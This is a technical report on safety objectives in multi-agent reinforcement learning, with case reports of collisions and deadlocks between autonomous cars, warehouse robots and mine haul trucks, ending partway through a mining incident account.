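# Collisions between autonomous machines, and the case for putting safety into multi-agent reinforcement learning objectives

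## Background: how groups of agents are trained, and where safety can enter

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's gains depend on what the others do. An agent is any machine or program that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions, such as a warehouse robot, a driverless car, a drone or a trading program. Such machines already share roads, warehouses, water and airspace, and some have hit or blocked one another. The standard method trains agents to maximise their average score. Critics of this method want a separate limit on harm that a higher score cannot offset.

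### Two robots and one aisle

Two delivery robots start at opposite ends of a warehouse aisle that is wide enough for only one. One has to carry a shelf east and the other has to carry one west, but neither can see far enough to know whether the other has already set out. At every time step, each robot chooses an action, such as moving forward or waiting, according to a rule called its policy. The policy is often a neural network that takes the robot's observations as input and outputs a probability for each action. After acting, the robot receives a reward, a number computed from a formula the designers wrote. In this example, the formula gives 10 for a delivery and 0 for everything else. A run from the start to the last delivery or a time limit is called an episode.

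The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the field's main textbook, interpret γ in two equivalent ways. γ can be the weight on future rewards, or 1 − γ can be the chance that the episode ends early after any given step, for instance because a battery dies. If γ is 0.95 and the aisle takes five steps to cross, an eastbound robot that enters at once and gets through has a return of 10 × 0.95⁵, about 7.7. If it first waits five steps, by which time any oncoming robot has left the aisle, its return is 10 × 0.95¹⁰, about 6.0.

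The same policy can earn different returns in different episodes, because the other robot is only sometimes in the aisle. Standard reinforcement learning therefore maximises the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose an oncoming robot is in the aisle one time in ten, and a collision ends the episode with nothing delivered. Entering at once then has an expected return of 0.9 × 7.7, or about 7.0, compared with 6.0 for waiting. A robot that maximises expected return enters at once and collides with the other robot in a tenth of its episodes. Albrecht and colleagues note that reinforcement learning assumes the goal can, in principle, be expressed as maximising expected returns, and the argument over safety is largely about that assumption.

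### The Markov game

The usual mathematical model for several such agents is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, as Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, recounts in lecture notes for an MIT course. It has these parts:

- a set of agents, 1 to n (here n = 2);
- a set of states S, each recording where the robots are, which way they face and what they carry;
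- a set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i, which combine into a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′;
- a reward function Rᵢ(s, a, s′) for each agent i;
- a distribution over starting states, and the discount factor γ.

The transition function depends on the joint action, so an action that is harmless on its own can lead to a collision. When the eastbound robot moves forward, whether it crashes depends on what the westbound robot does in the same step or the next few. Real robots also see only part of the state, so in a more general version of the model each agent receives an observation instead of the full state. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. With six actions per robot, three robots have 216 joint actions and five have 7,776.

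Designers must also decide who receives which reward. Under a shared team reward, both robots get 10 whenever either one delivers. If one crosses first and the other follows, each robot's return is 7.7 + 6.0 = 13.7, whichever goes first, so neither loses anything by giving way. Under separate rewards, each robot gets 10 only for its own delivery, and the one that gives way ends up with 6.0 instead of 7.7. Team rewards remove this conflict but make learning harder, because a shared reward doesn't show whose action produced it. A robot at the far end of the building is also penalized for a crash in one aisle. Driving mixes the two situations, since cars have a common interest in avoiding collisions while each has its own interest in a short trip. Albrecht and colleagues make this point and count such cases among the hardest in MARL.

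### Learning among other learners

Hold the westbound robot's policy π₂ fixed for a moment. From the eastbound robot's side, the other robot is then just a moving part of the warehouse. Farina writes this out by averaging over the other agent's actions:

T̃(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) · π₂(a₂ | s), summed over all a₂.

T̃ describes an ordinary single-agent problem, but it depends on π₂, which keeps changing during training. Early on, when both robots act more or less at random, the eastbound one might find the aisle occupied half the time. Entering is then worth about 3.9, so it learns to wait. Later the westbound robot becomes cautious and the chance of a meeting falls to one in ten. Entering is worth 7.0 again, and what the eastbound robot learned is out of date. This problem is called non-stationarity. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the usual conditions for convergence in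 single-agent learning are generally not enough here, and the existing proofs cover only restricted games, in some cases games with two agents and two actions each. Non-stationarity also matters for safety in practice, because a collision rate measured halfway through training describes encounters with partners that have since changed.

Agents need partners to train with, and a popular choice is self-play, which means training a policy against copies or earlier versions of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term this way, though some older work also applies it to agents that share only a learning algorithm. Training a single policy through self-play is fast because every copy's experience improves the same network, but it requires the agents to have symmetrical roles. One of the earliest successes of self-play was TD-Gammon,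 a backgammon program from the early 1990s that reached champion level.

Self-play can also produce conventions that work only among the copies. In the aisle, "eastbound goes first" and "westbound goes first" work equally well and earn the same reward. Suppose two manufacturers train their robots separately and end up with opposite rules. Each fleet may have had no failures in its own training, but when the first firm's robot heads east and the second firm's heads west, both enter. When they swap directions, both wait indefinitely.

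### Three ways of handling harm

People who say that an agent "learned to avoid collisions" may mean any of three designs, and treating these as the same causes much confusion.

The simplest reward ignores collisions. The Multi-Robot Warehouse, a simulator that many MARL researchers use, rewards agents only for delivering requested shelves. It needs no collision penalty because its robots cannot crash. According to *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments*, when two robots try to move to the same spot, the simulator gives priority to the one that is also blocking others, and otherwise picks one arbitrarily. This is a sensible simplification for studying how agents coordinate when rewards are sparse, but it means that policies are trained without any examples of contact.

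A collision penalty is more common in work on driving. A crash reduces the same reward that the agent receives for making progress. The textbook's sketch of a driving reward includes a large negative number for any collision, along with terms for short trips and smooth braking. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) has a version simple enough to check by hand. Agents move on a grid, and each receives 10 when it first reaches the target. Until then, it loses 1 plus its distance from the target at each step. If two agents share any cell other than the target, each loses a further r_collision. The paper calls this a "soft safety constraint", but it is a penalty. If an agent is three cells from the target and another agent is in its path, pausing for one step lowers its return by 4, ignoring discounting. If r_collision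 is below 4, the agent's own return is therefore higher when it goes straight through.

In the aisle, let P be the penalty for a meeting, counted after discounting. Entering at once is now worth 7.0 − 0.1P, and the robot switches to waiting once P passes about 10. A penalty can therefore work if it is chosen well, but the right value depends on everything else in the formula. Suppose the designers set P at 20, and the warehouse later raises the reward for a delivery from 10 to 50. Entering is then worth 32.8 and waiting 29.9, so the robot goes back to entering even though the penalty hasn't changed.

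The remaining design records crashes or other rule-breaking in a separate number, the cost, rather than in the reward. Training looks for the highest return among policies whose cost stays under a set limit, called a constraint. This model is a constrained Markov game. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) gives the whole team one cost function and one budget per episode, while other versions give each agent its own limits. If the limit in the aisle is one meeting per hundred episodes, entering at once exceeds it tenfold, whether a delivery earns 10 or 50.

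A limit of this kind is weaker than it may sound, because the best policy that respects it still enters at once in a tenth of the episodes and waits in the rest, which uses up the whole allowance. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains that optimal policies under such limits may have to be random for this reason. It also describes alternatives. A designer can cap the probability of ever reaching a failure state, which is the same as counting 1 for each episode with a failure and limiting the average, or can apply the limit at every step, so that no violation is acceptable. Per-step limits are hard for learning algorithms to handle, and engineers often enforce them with a safety filter, a component outside the learned policy that checks each action and replaces dangerous ones.

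The penalty and the limit on average cost are closely related mathematically. A standard way to impose such a limit is to multiply the cost by a weight and subtract it from the reward. The algorithm raises the weight while the agents exceed the limit and lowers it when they are below it, searching for the value that a designer would otherwise have to guess. Kushwaha and colleagues object that a fixed weighted sum needs tuning and doesn't guarantee that the limit holds. Setting a limit also takes judgement. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a loose cost function may fail to protect anyone and that a limit of zero can ruin performance. For example, a robot could avoid all collisions by never entering the aisle, but then it couldn't do any work there.

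Return-only optimisation means training agents to maximise expected return, with no separate limit on harm. The term applies whether or not the reward penalises collisions, because in either case a crash matters only through its effect on the return.

### The claim under test

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced the MACPO algorithm for training under limits on average cost. To motivate the work, Gu and colleagues write in the introduction that policies that purely maximise reward are "rarely applicable to real-world problems". They illustrate this with a warehouse robot, which should not damage its parts while delivering an item, and a self-driving car, which should not run a red light to arrive sooner. They add that joint actions can be hazardous even when each agent's own action is safe locally.

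The claim is easy to accept for rewards that ignore collisions, at least where machines can really collide. It is much less obvious for rewards that penalize them. A large enough penalty makes the robot in the aisle wait every time, and someone who trains agents for long enough with a sensible penalty may get very few crashes without needing a second number. Any serious test of the claim must therefore include penalties that competent people chose.

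A measure of safety has to specify which failures it counts. A collision is physical contact. Many benchmarks and crash reports single out at-fault collisions, which are those caused by the vehicle under evaluation. Each source has its own rules for assigning fault, so two sources can classify the same crash differently. In a near miss, machines come closer than some threshold of distance or time without touching, so the count depends on the threshold chosen. In a deadlock, agents block one another and none can proceed. A reward for deliveries already discourages deadlock, because stuck robots deliver nothing, but a limit on collisions does not. An experiment that reports crashes without also reporting completed trips can therefore make a deadlocked fleet look safe.

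A fleet can also fail by repeating one error. If a thousand robots run the same policy and that policy misreads a reflective strip on the floor, all of them will go wrong at such strips, perhaps at around the same time. This can happen even when the robots are far apart, so a penalty or limit on collisions between agents may not prevent it.

The kinds of evidence on these questions differ in what they can show. Case reports show that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, and often how. They give no rate, and unless the operator has published the training objective, they cannot show that it caused the failure. Fleet records give rates, but for a whole product, which may combine learned policies with safety filters, maps and human staff. Theory can establish what an optimal agent does in a game with stated probabilities and rewards, but not how closely a road or a warehouse resembles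 that game. An audit of published reward functions shows what researchers rewarded their agents for doing, but the trained policies may behave better or worse than the formula suggests. Controlled experiments are the best way to isolate the effect of the objective, because the experimenter can change it and hold everything else fixed, though usually in a simulator or with a handful of machines. They are particularly poor at detecting rare events. If a policy crashes once in 100,000 episodes, a test of 1,000 episodes will show no crash 99 times out of 100.

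## Case reports from roads: driverless cars that hit each other or a delivery robot

In the best-known road collisions between driverless machines, both were moving slowly and nobody was injured. These cases are useful mainly because they show how two machines that usually avoid obstacles can still hit each other. The fullest account is of a collision during a 2007 race, after which the two teams compared their logs and published the results together. Operators of commercial robotaxis have disclosed much less about their collisions, so readers can often tell what each machine did but can only guess why.

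### The MIT–Cornell collision

On 3 November 2007, DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, held the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars, at a former air force base in Victorville, California. Eleven cars shared the streets with human drivers. Each had to cover 60 miles under California's traffic code, and DARPA added time penalties for dangerous driving. A human driver in a chase vehicle followed each car and could pause it by radio. About four and a half hours into the race, Cornell's car, Skynet, and MIT's car, Talos, collided at an intersection. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008) reconstructed the accident from both cars' logs in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*.

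Skynet got to the intersection first. It went about two car lengths in, stopped, backed up nearly to the stop line, crept forward and stopped again. The problem started with how Cornell's software represented the lane, as a polygon around the GPS points that DARPA had supplied. This worked on straight roads but cut off part of the lane in sharp turns, and at this turn concrete barriers filled much of what remained. The planner accepted only paths inside the polygon, so a small error in the estimated position of a barrier could leave it with no acceptable path. When that happened, the car braked.

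Next, the software matched some sensor readings to the wrong object and detected a nonexistent obstacle in the lane for about two seconds. Skynet braked hard and started a recovery routine, which it used ten times in the six-hour race. The routine relaxed the planner's limits in stages. Skynet first backed up to get a better angle, then tried the turn again while ignoring small obstacles, and then ignored the lane boundaries too. The barriers still seemed to block the way. The routine did not allow a second reverse, because the car might have gone back and forth forever, so Skynet stood in the intersection and waited for the error to clear.

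Talos should have waited in line behind Skynet's chase vehicle. A bug in MIT's mapping code had made the lane three metres too wide on the left, and Talos used the extra room to drive around the chase vehicle as it would around a parked car. Its next goal was a point on the stop line. Talos stopped when Skynet backed onto that point, then drove up to the line once Skynet had moved off it. No traffic was coming from the left, so Talos entered the intersection.

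MIT's software sorted everything into static and moving obstacles, without identifying cars specifically, and counted an object as moving only above 3 metres per second, or about 7 miles per hour. The threshold was this high because a moving car's sensors see a changing portion of each wall and barrier, which looks much like slow movement. With a lower threshold, Talos would have braked for many walls. The team had earlier tried recognising vehicles, but in a test in June 2007 the software briefly lost track of a waiting car, registered it as a new arrival and took that car's turn.

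Talos's planner closed off an area in front of moving obstacles but not static ones. Skynet had been stopped and then moved at only about 1.5 metres per second, so Talos treated it as static throughout. The planner usually also kept some distance in front of and behind a stopped car, but not inside intersections, where MIT's engineers expected static objects to be signposts, traffic islands or trees. Talos therefore planned a path around Skynet's left side and then sharply right, close in front of it, to line up with the exit lane.

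This path would have worked if Skynet had stayed where it was. As Talos pulled out, however, a slight change in the laser readings made Skynet's own path look clear, and Skynet drove forward. Its software ignored Talos for two reasons. Talos was outside the lane polygon, so the part of the software that monitored traffic left it out, and it was not yet in front of Skynet, so the path planner had nothing to avoid. The lasers on Skynet's sides gave only a weak position and no speed. The logs then record the following:

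- One second before contact, Talos came into view of Skynet's front lasers, and Skynet began to track it as a moving obstacle. With barriers on one side and Talos on the other, Skynet had no way to swerve.
- At 0.55 seconds, Talos's planner lost its last feasible path and called for an emergency stop. Talos was travelling at about 2 metres per second.
- At about 0.5 seconds, Talos was too close for Skynet to sense properly. Skynet's software assumed that Talos would hold its speed and heading.
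- At 0.4 seconds, DARPA paused Talos.
- At contact, Talos was moving at 1.5 metres per second. It came to rest 0.75 seconds later, after the impact had pushed it about 30 centimetres.

Both cars had minor scrapes and went on to finish the race.

Fletcher and colleagues list seven contributing factors and regard only the lane-width bug as a simple mistake. The others came from hard trade-offs. Cornell's method of grouping sensor readings sometimes produced phantom objects. MIT's method avoided most of those but made no predictions for slow objects. If Skynet had been moving faster than 3 metres per second, Talos would have classed it as moving and given way.

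Better recognition of vehicles might have helped only somewhat. After the race, Fletcher and colleagues ran an image-based vehicle detector on Talos's recordings. It found Skynet and the chase vehicle in only a fraction of the frames, and it also reported vehicles that were not there. Even a perfect detector would have shown only that a car was stationary, not whether it was parked or about to pull out.

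### Other encounters in the same race

Fletcher and colleagues used the webcast and the logs to identify seven collisions or close calls between robots during the six hours, and Talos was in five of them. An hour and a half before the collision with Skynet, Talos had hit another team's car, Caroline, in an open area without lanes. Caroline was standing still and then drove slowly towards Talos. Talos's software again treated the other car as a static object and kept adjusting its path to pass on the left until no path remained, and Talos braked too late. Organisers retired Caroline from the race soon afterwards. In both of the race's collisions between robots, Talos did not predict where a slowly approaching car would go.

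In two of the close calls, Talos was waiting at an intersection for an oncoming car, which also stopped. Because the other car was no longer approaching, Talos's estimate of the time until it arrived went to infinity, and the software treated the way as clear. Talos set off, and then so did the other car. The first time, Talos braked and swerved hard left to avoid a car called Odin. The second time, a car called Ben stopped while Talos finished its turn. In both cases, stopping did not indicate which car would go next.

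The human drivers on the course handled this kind of uncertainty differently. When Skynet paused in the oncoming lane, the driver of a chase vehicle drove over the curb to stay well clear of it, although there was enough room on the road. Drivers of the traffic cars were unnerved that they couldn't make eye contact with a robot, so they watched its front wheels to judge where it would go.

The race fits the argument about training objectives poorly, because engineers designed both planners by hand and neither car drove with a policy trained to maximise return. Moreover, Skynet's path planner already had both of the usual devices for keeping a distance. It minimised a weighted sum that rewarded speed and penalised sharp curves, hard acceleration and passing closer to obstacles than desired. It also had a minimum distance to each obstacle that no path could violate. Neither the penalty nor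 the limit helped, because both applied only to obstacles that affected the planned path, and Talos did not until it was too late. Even a strict limit on collisions can fail if the predictions it relies on are wrong.

Talos's limits also conflicted. When it could no longer find a path that kept within its lane and stopped safely, it braked but kept the steering from its last valid plan, which sent it into Skynet. Fletcher and colleagues recommend that a planner in an emergency should relax the lane limit and focus entirely on avoiding the collision. The exit road was one-way, so Talos could have crossed a lane boundary with little risk of meeting oncoming traffic. Designers who write safety requirements as constraints still have to decide which to relax when they can't all be met.

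### A robotaxi and a delivery robot in West Hollywood

On the evening of 27 December 2024, a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a Serve Robotics sidewalk delivery robot at an intersection in West Hollywood. Waymo described the sequence of events in a crash report to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, *Report 30270-9560*, 2025). The public copy omits the exact day and the street names, but its other details match this collision, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2026) lists a Waymo collision report for that date.

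The car was heading east with a green light and signalling a right turn. The robot was crossing the street that the car was about to enter, while the pedestrian signal showed a steady red hand. The robot stopped in the leftmost lane, and the car began to turn into the rightmost one. Then the robot started moving again, and the front of the car hit it at 4 miles per hour.

TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) adds details from a bystander's video and from both companies. In the video, the robot reaches the curb, backs up slightly to correct its position and is heading for the ramp when the car hits it. A Waymo spokesperson said that the robot had paused at the curb before driving into the turning lane, and that the car braked hard before contact. The machines stayed stuck together for about a minute. The robotaxi had no passenger. TechCrunch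 reports that neither machine was damaged, but Waymo's filing, the more formal record, lists damage to both. The damage was presumably slight.

The spokesperson also said that the car's software had correctly recognised the robot as an inanimate object, and that it drives more cautiously around pedestrians, especially children. The label was accurate, although much of the joking about the accident concerned it. But the safety of the turn depended on whether the robot would move again, and "inanimate" is a poor guide to that when an object has wheels and a motor. The sequence in the filing is consistent with the software predicting that the stopped robot would stay stopped, much as Talos's software did with Skynet. Waymo's public statements do not include the predicted path, so this is only a plausible reading. The software may instead have predicted the movement correctly and braked too late.

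A Serve spokesperson told TechCrunch that a remote supervisor was controlling the robot, as was the company's practice at intersections, and that none of its robots had collided with a robotaxi before. The collision was therefore not purely between two autonomous systems, and the supervisor may have expected the car to wait. AI Incident Database's *Incident 881*, which relies on the TechCrunch article alone, still lists the robot's navigation system among the AI systems allegedly involved. Counting this entry as a failure of autonomous agents would overstate the role of autonomy in the collision.

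### Two cars from the same company

When machines from different makers collide, one obvious possible cause is that each was built without knowledge of the other. Cars from the same maker, Waymo, have also hit each other.

At 1:27 p.m. one day in July 2025, two driverless Waymo cars were leaving neighbouring parking stalls in Phoenix. According to NHTSA's *Report 30270-11424* (2025), a filing by Waymo, the first car backed out and stopped, ready to drive forward and to the left. The second car then began to back out of the stall to the first car's left. The first car drove forward, and its front left corner hit the right side of the still-reversing second car. The speed was 5 miles per hour, and both cars were in autonomous mode. Waymo had to report the crash because both cars were damaged and needed towing. The filing matches a video from a parking lot at Phoenix Sky Harbor airport, which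 *Waymo crashes into a Waymo in a Phoenix parking lot* (Juurikas, 2025) dates to 30 July. The news site LatestLY reported that neither car had passengers and that Waymo said it was investigating the cause.

The second car began to move while the first was standing still, and the first then set off while the second was moving. Either could have prevented the crash by waiting. Waymo's narrative describes only the cars' movements, so it is unclear whether the first car failed to detect the second, predicted that it would stop, or predicted that there was time to get past. Juurikas notes that Waymo cars had been seen in standoffs before, in depots and sometimes on streets, but these usually ended with the cars stranded until a remote operator took over.

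On Saturday 6 December 2025, two Waymo cars touched on a dead-end street in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked a third. Zhou (2025), in *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, dates the viral video to that day, and a post by the local station ABC7, included in MotorBiscuit's *3 Waymo Crash and Standoff Traps SF Neighborhood*, confirms the year. A Waymo spokesperson told Zhou that the two cars were empty and made "minor contact at a low speed" during a multi-point turn on a congested street.

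The video shows only the aftermath, and reporters interpreted it differently. Zhou describes one car as facing uphill and the other as apparently coming out of a driveway. Landymore, in *Two Self-Driving Waymos Just Crashed Into Each Other, Trapping a Third Waymo*, describes one car as sideways in the street with its bumper against the other's, and infers that it was turning around when the other hit it. According to Landymore, Waymo told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that both cars were making multi-point turns to get out. The third car stood about a dozen feet away and trapped a resident who had just driven out of a garage. In a later video, a man who seems to be a Waymo employee gets into the sideways car and backs it up manually. The other car then starts to drive off by itself, but stops again.

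The California DMV list has no Waymo entry for 6 December. That doesn't contradict the video, because the reporting requirement applies only to companies that are testing vehicles, and only to collisions that cause property damage, injury or death. A light touch between two bumpers may not have qualified.

### Encounters between companies in 2026

By autumn 2026, Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla were all running driverless taxis in Austin, Texas. In October a bystander filmed one car from each company stuck on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. According to 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, a Waymo and a Zoox met while heading in opposite directions, and a Tesla Cybercab got caught up with them. The bystander said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way, and that the street was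 still blocked after several attempts. The report doesn't mention any contact between the cars.

The cars deadlocked even though one of them apparently tried to yield. In the aisle example from the previous section, a robot that gives way solves the problem at once. With three vehicles and parked cars on either side, it may also matter where the yielding car goes and whether the others use the space. The 快科技 report attributes the deadlock to the lack of any channel through which cars from different companies could agree on who goes first. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the evidence is a short video and a bystander's description. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, offers a related explanation: developers trained these cars to cope with erratic human drivers, and now the cars meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in different ways.

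A few days later, a Waymo in Austin turned right into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between two Waymos (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*). This standoff began with an ordinary driving error that would have caused trouble for a human driver in the Cybercab's place too.

In the most serious recent crash involving two robotaxis, on 16 November 2026, two Waymos were stopped at an intersection in Phoenix when an oncoming car hit one at speed and pushed it into the other. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that three people were taken to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. Police said speed may have been a factor. A simple count of contacts between driverless cars would include this crash, although it had little to do with how the robotaxis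 interacted and neither had made a wrong prediction about the other.

### Which causes recur

The best-supported cause is misprediction, in which one machine plans as if another will stay put or keep going, and it doesn't. The 2007 logs show this directly for the collisions between Talos and Skynet and between Talos and Caroline. The West Hollywood and Phoenix collisions look similar from the outside. In all four cases, at least one machine had just been standing still, and a stationary vehicle gives few clues about its next move. A rule that stationary objects will probably stay still works well for walls, barriers and parked cars, which are most of what a car passes, but it fails for a vehicle that has stopped for a temporary reason.

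Misclassification contributes to this but seems secondary. Talos had no category for a car that had stopped in the middle of driving, and Waymo's software may have lacked an equivalent category for a delivery robot. Misclassification is a less likely explanation in the Phoenix car park, since Waymo's software presumably recognises a Waymo. A correct label helps only if the software also uses it to predict movement correctly.

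Fletcher and colleagues hoped that cars would one day transmit their intentions and coordinate better than people do with eye contact, though they expected difficulties with vehicles that lack the system or send inaccurate data. Even a crude message from Skynet might have prevented its collision with Talos. Skynet's software could have sent a message that it was trying to move, which Talos's software had no way to infer. It could not have said when it would move, because its estimate of whether the path was clear kept changing from one planning cycle to the next. Communication between different companies' cars requires an agreement on what to send and whom to trust. It should be much easier within one company, so the two Waymo collisions suggest that the lack of a common standard may not be the whole explanation. Waymo has not said what, if anything, those cars exchanged.

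The evidence that symmetrical behaviour causes these collisions is weaker. Two cars with the same software that meet in mirror-image positions may both go or both wait, and the San Francisco cars were apparently both turning around in the same dead end. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University whom Zhou interviewed, thinks each car acts independently to stay safe, which can cause confusion when they face each other in a tight space. But Talos and Skynet ran software that their teams had developed separately, and they collided through quite different errors. The Phoenix cars were at different stages of the same manoeuvre. Identical software may make some encounters worse, but separately developed software can produce the same hesitation, as it did in the close calls at the intersections in 2007.

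### Counting the cases

These cases do not show how common such collisions are. Most of the recent ones became known because somebody filmed them and the video was funny, while uneventful encounters, such as one robotaxi waiting for another to pass, attract little attention. Waymo reported more than 1,400 crashes to the federal regulator between July 2021 and mid-November 2025, but Zhou points out that the data do not separate crashes with other autonomous vehicles from those with human drivers. For example, the form for the Phoenix collision lists "SUV" as what the car crashed with, and only the narrative identifies the SUV as another Waymo. On the form for the delivery robot collision, the same field refers the reader to the narrative.

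Reading the narratives can turn up more cases. Waymo (2025) mentions another report in the notes to its published safety data, involving two of its own cars, one of them parked in a valid space. Whether it belongs with the others depends on what is being counted, since a parked car isn't choosing any actions. Even a complete list of collisions would leave out standoffs like the one in Austin, which produce no crash report because there is no contact. Calculating a rate also requires a denominator, ideally the number of times two driverless machines came close enough to interfere with each other. Miles driven are only a rough substitute.

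We can learn even less from the cases about training objectives. Waymo has not published the training objective for the cars that collided, and outsiders have explained the same accident in opposite ways. Banafa attributes standoffs and minor bumps like the San Francisco one to too much caution. Landymore suspects too little caution, because Waymo had recently changed its software to make the cars drive more aggressively. MotorBiscuit likewise counts the accident among a string of incidents since an update meant to make the cars "confidently assertive". A stricter limit on collisions might have kept the cars apart if they were too aggressive, but it might have left them stuck for longer if they were too cautious. Deciding between these explanations would require logs like those MIT and Cornell published.

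## Case reports from warehouses, mines, water, air and markets

Accident investigators and mine regulators have explained some collisions away from public roads in more detail than robotaxi operators have explained theirs. Some of the machines involved follow routes from a central computer, and others decide for themselves by following their own rules. Nobody has shown that a machine in any of the accidents below was using a policy it had learned by trial and error.

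### The fire in Erith

On 16 July 2021, three robots collided in a warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started a fire. The warehouse belonged to Ocado, a British online supermarket that also sells warehouse technology. According to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), the call came at 12:42, and crews had the fire under control by 2:17 the next morning. Fifteen engines and around 100 firefighters attended. About 800 staff had left the building before the firefighters arrived, and no injuries were reported.

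Erith was Ocado's largest automated warehouse, Reuters reported at the time, and it handled around 150,000 orders a week, according to The Grocer. Hellard's *Ocado bot collision causes warehouse fire* describes hundreds of robots working there on a raised grid, many of them at speed. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) puts the damage at less than 1% of the grid. The site reopened for deliveries on 18 July, and orders packed there started going out again the following week. In the meantime, Ocado cancelled thousands of orders or moved them to other sites.

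Nobody has published how the collision started the fire. The public statements don't give the robots' speed or say whether a battery broke, so it is only a guess that the collision was a light bump. The best clue comes from an earlier fire at Ocado's warehouse in Andover, in southern England, in February 2019. Bateman's *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* attributes that fire to a fault in a battery charging unit, which set fire to the plastic lid of a single robot. There was no collision, yet the fire burned for days and destroyed the building, which accounted for about a tenth of Ocado's capacity. The local fire authority criticised the company's delay in calling the fire service, according to The Big Red Guide, a fire-industry publication.

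One burning robot was therefore enough to destroy a warehouse of this kind. The robots carry batteries and plastic parts and work close together, and a fire among them can be hard to reach. The London brigade described the Erith fire as "deep seated", and crews were still damping down hot spots on Saturday. Ocado credits the limited damage at Erith to its fire precautions, many of them introduced after a 2019 safety review. If that is right, most of the difference between losing 1% of a grid and losing a whole building came from what happened after the fire started, which a better driving policy would not have changed. A cost function that counts contacts between robots would score the Erith collision the same as a harmless bump.

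The statement also doesn't explain how the robots were routed or why the three collided. Central software usually assigns routes on dense grids like this one. If it did at Erith, the robots were not deciding among themselves who should go first, and the most likely faults are an error in the schedule, an error in the robots' estimates of their positions, or a robot's failure to carry out an order. This is conjecture, and nothing public indicates whether any part of the system had learned its behaviour. The fire is a good example of how a collision can escalate, but it is weak evidence for or against any way of training agents.

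### Driverless trucks in mines

Mines have used autonomous haul trucks for more than ten years. About 1,070 were in operation worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024). A central control system assigns roads and gives each truck a "permission line" showing the path it is about to take, while sensors on the truck make it brake for obstacles. Controllers on site or in a distant city supervise the fleet, and one controller interviewed for an earlier study put the average load at 25 trucks per person. The accident reports do not mention machine learning.

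In a white paper, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 incident summaries that Western Australia's mining regulator published for 2010 to 2021. In the most common type, with 18 incidents, a person drove another vehicle into an autonomous truck's path, and seven of these incidents ended in a collision. They describe only four collisions between two haul trucks from autonomous fleets, and in one of them a person was driving one of the trucks. They also report that the overall risk of collision is markedly lower than with human drivers, so these cases show how such systems fail, not that they are less safe than human drivers.

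Two of the four collisions happened after rain. In March 2019, at BHP's Jimblebar mine, an empty truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. The regulator told ATN, an Australian trade magazine, that the empty truck was moving at about 14 km/h and the loaded one at 27 km/h. BHP had not slowed the fleet because the storm arrived suddenly. According to Mining Technology, the state's code of practice advised mines to suspend work in adverse weather but had no specific guidance on heavy rain. The regulator ordered the mine to put adequate controls in place while it investigated. The second collision was in February 2020, when a truck ran into the back of another on a ramp.

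Newer autonomous trucks still slide. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) describes an empty autonomous truck going down a ramp at only 8 km/h when it slid about 100 metres and hit another that was waiting. The same summary lists three more autonomous trucks that lost traction without hitting another vehicle.

The trucks in these accidents failed to follow their planned paths because the road was slippery, though the paths themselves did not obviously conflict. Controllers cannot see road conditions on their screens, so they rely on people in the mine to report them. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also doubt that emergency braking is always the best response once a truck is sliding, even though engineers in one such case concluded that the truck had worked as designed. A limit on collisions could make a learned policy slow down in the rain,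 but only if the training included wet roads and gave the policy some way to detect them.

Another group of accidents began when a wireless connection failed or came back. On 11 February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine reversed into a parked one. According to a newspaper report quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, the truck had stopped partway through reversing when the Wi-Fi dropped out. After the connection returned, its laser sensors detected the parked truck and it stayed still at first, but then it reversed anyway. Fortescue's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think something went wrong in the communication between the truck and the control room. Lincoln Daily News' *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident* gives Fortescue's own figure of 24.7 million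 kilometres of safe driving since 2012.

A similar accident in Queensland involved an excavator with a human operator. The operator had climbed out during a communications outage and was on the way back to the cab when the connection returned. Australia's Mining Monthly reports that an autonomous truck already in position then began to reverse and hit the excavator before the operator could move the boom. The state's inspectorate advised mines to review how they restart after an outage.

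The clearest official account concerns a near miss. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from Western Australia's Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety, reconstructs it:

- A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two autonomous trucks stopped.
- Staff assumed that the trucks had lost their connection and sent two operators to drive them away by hand.
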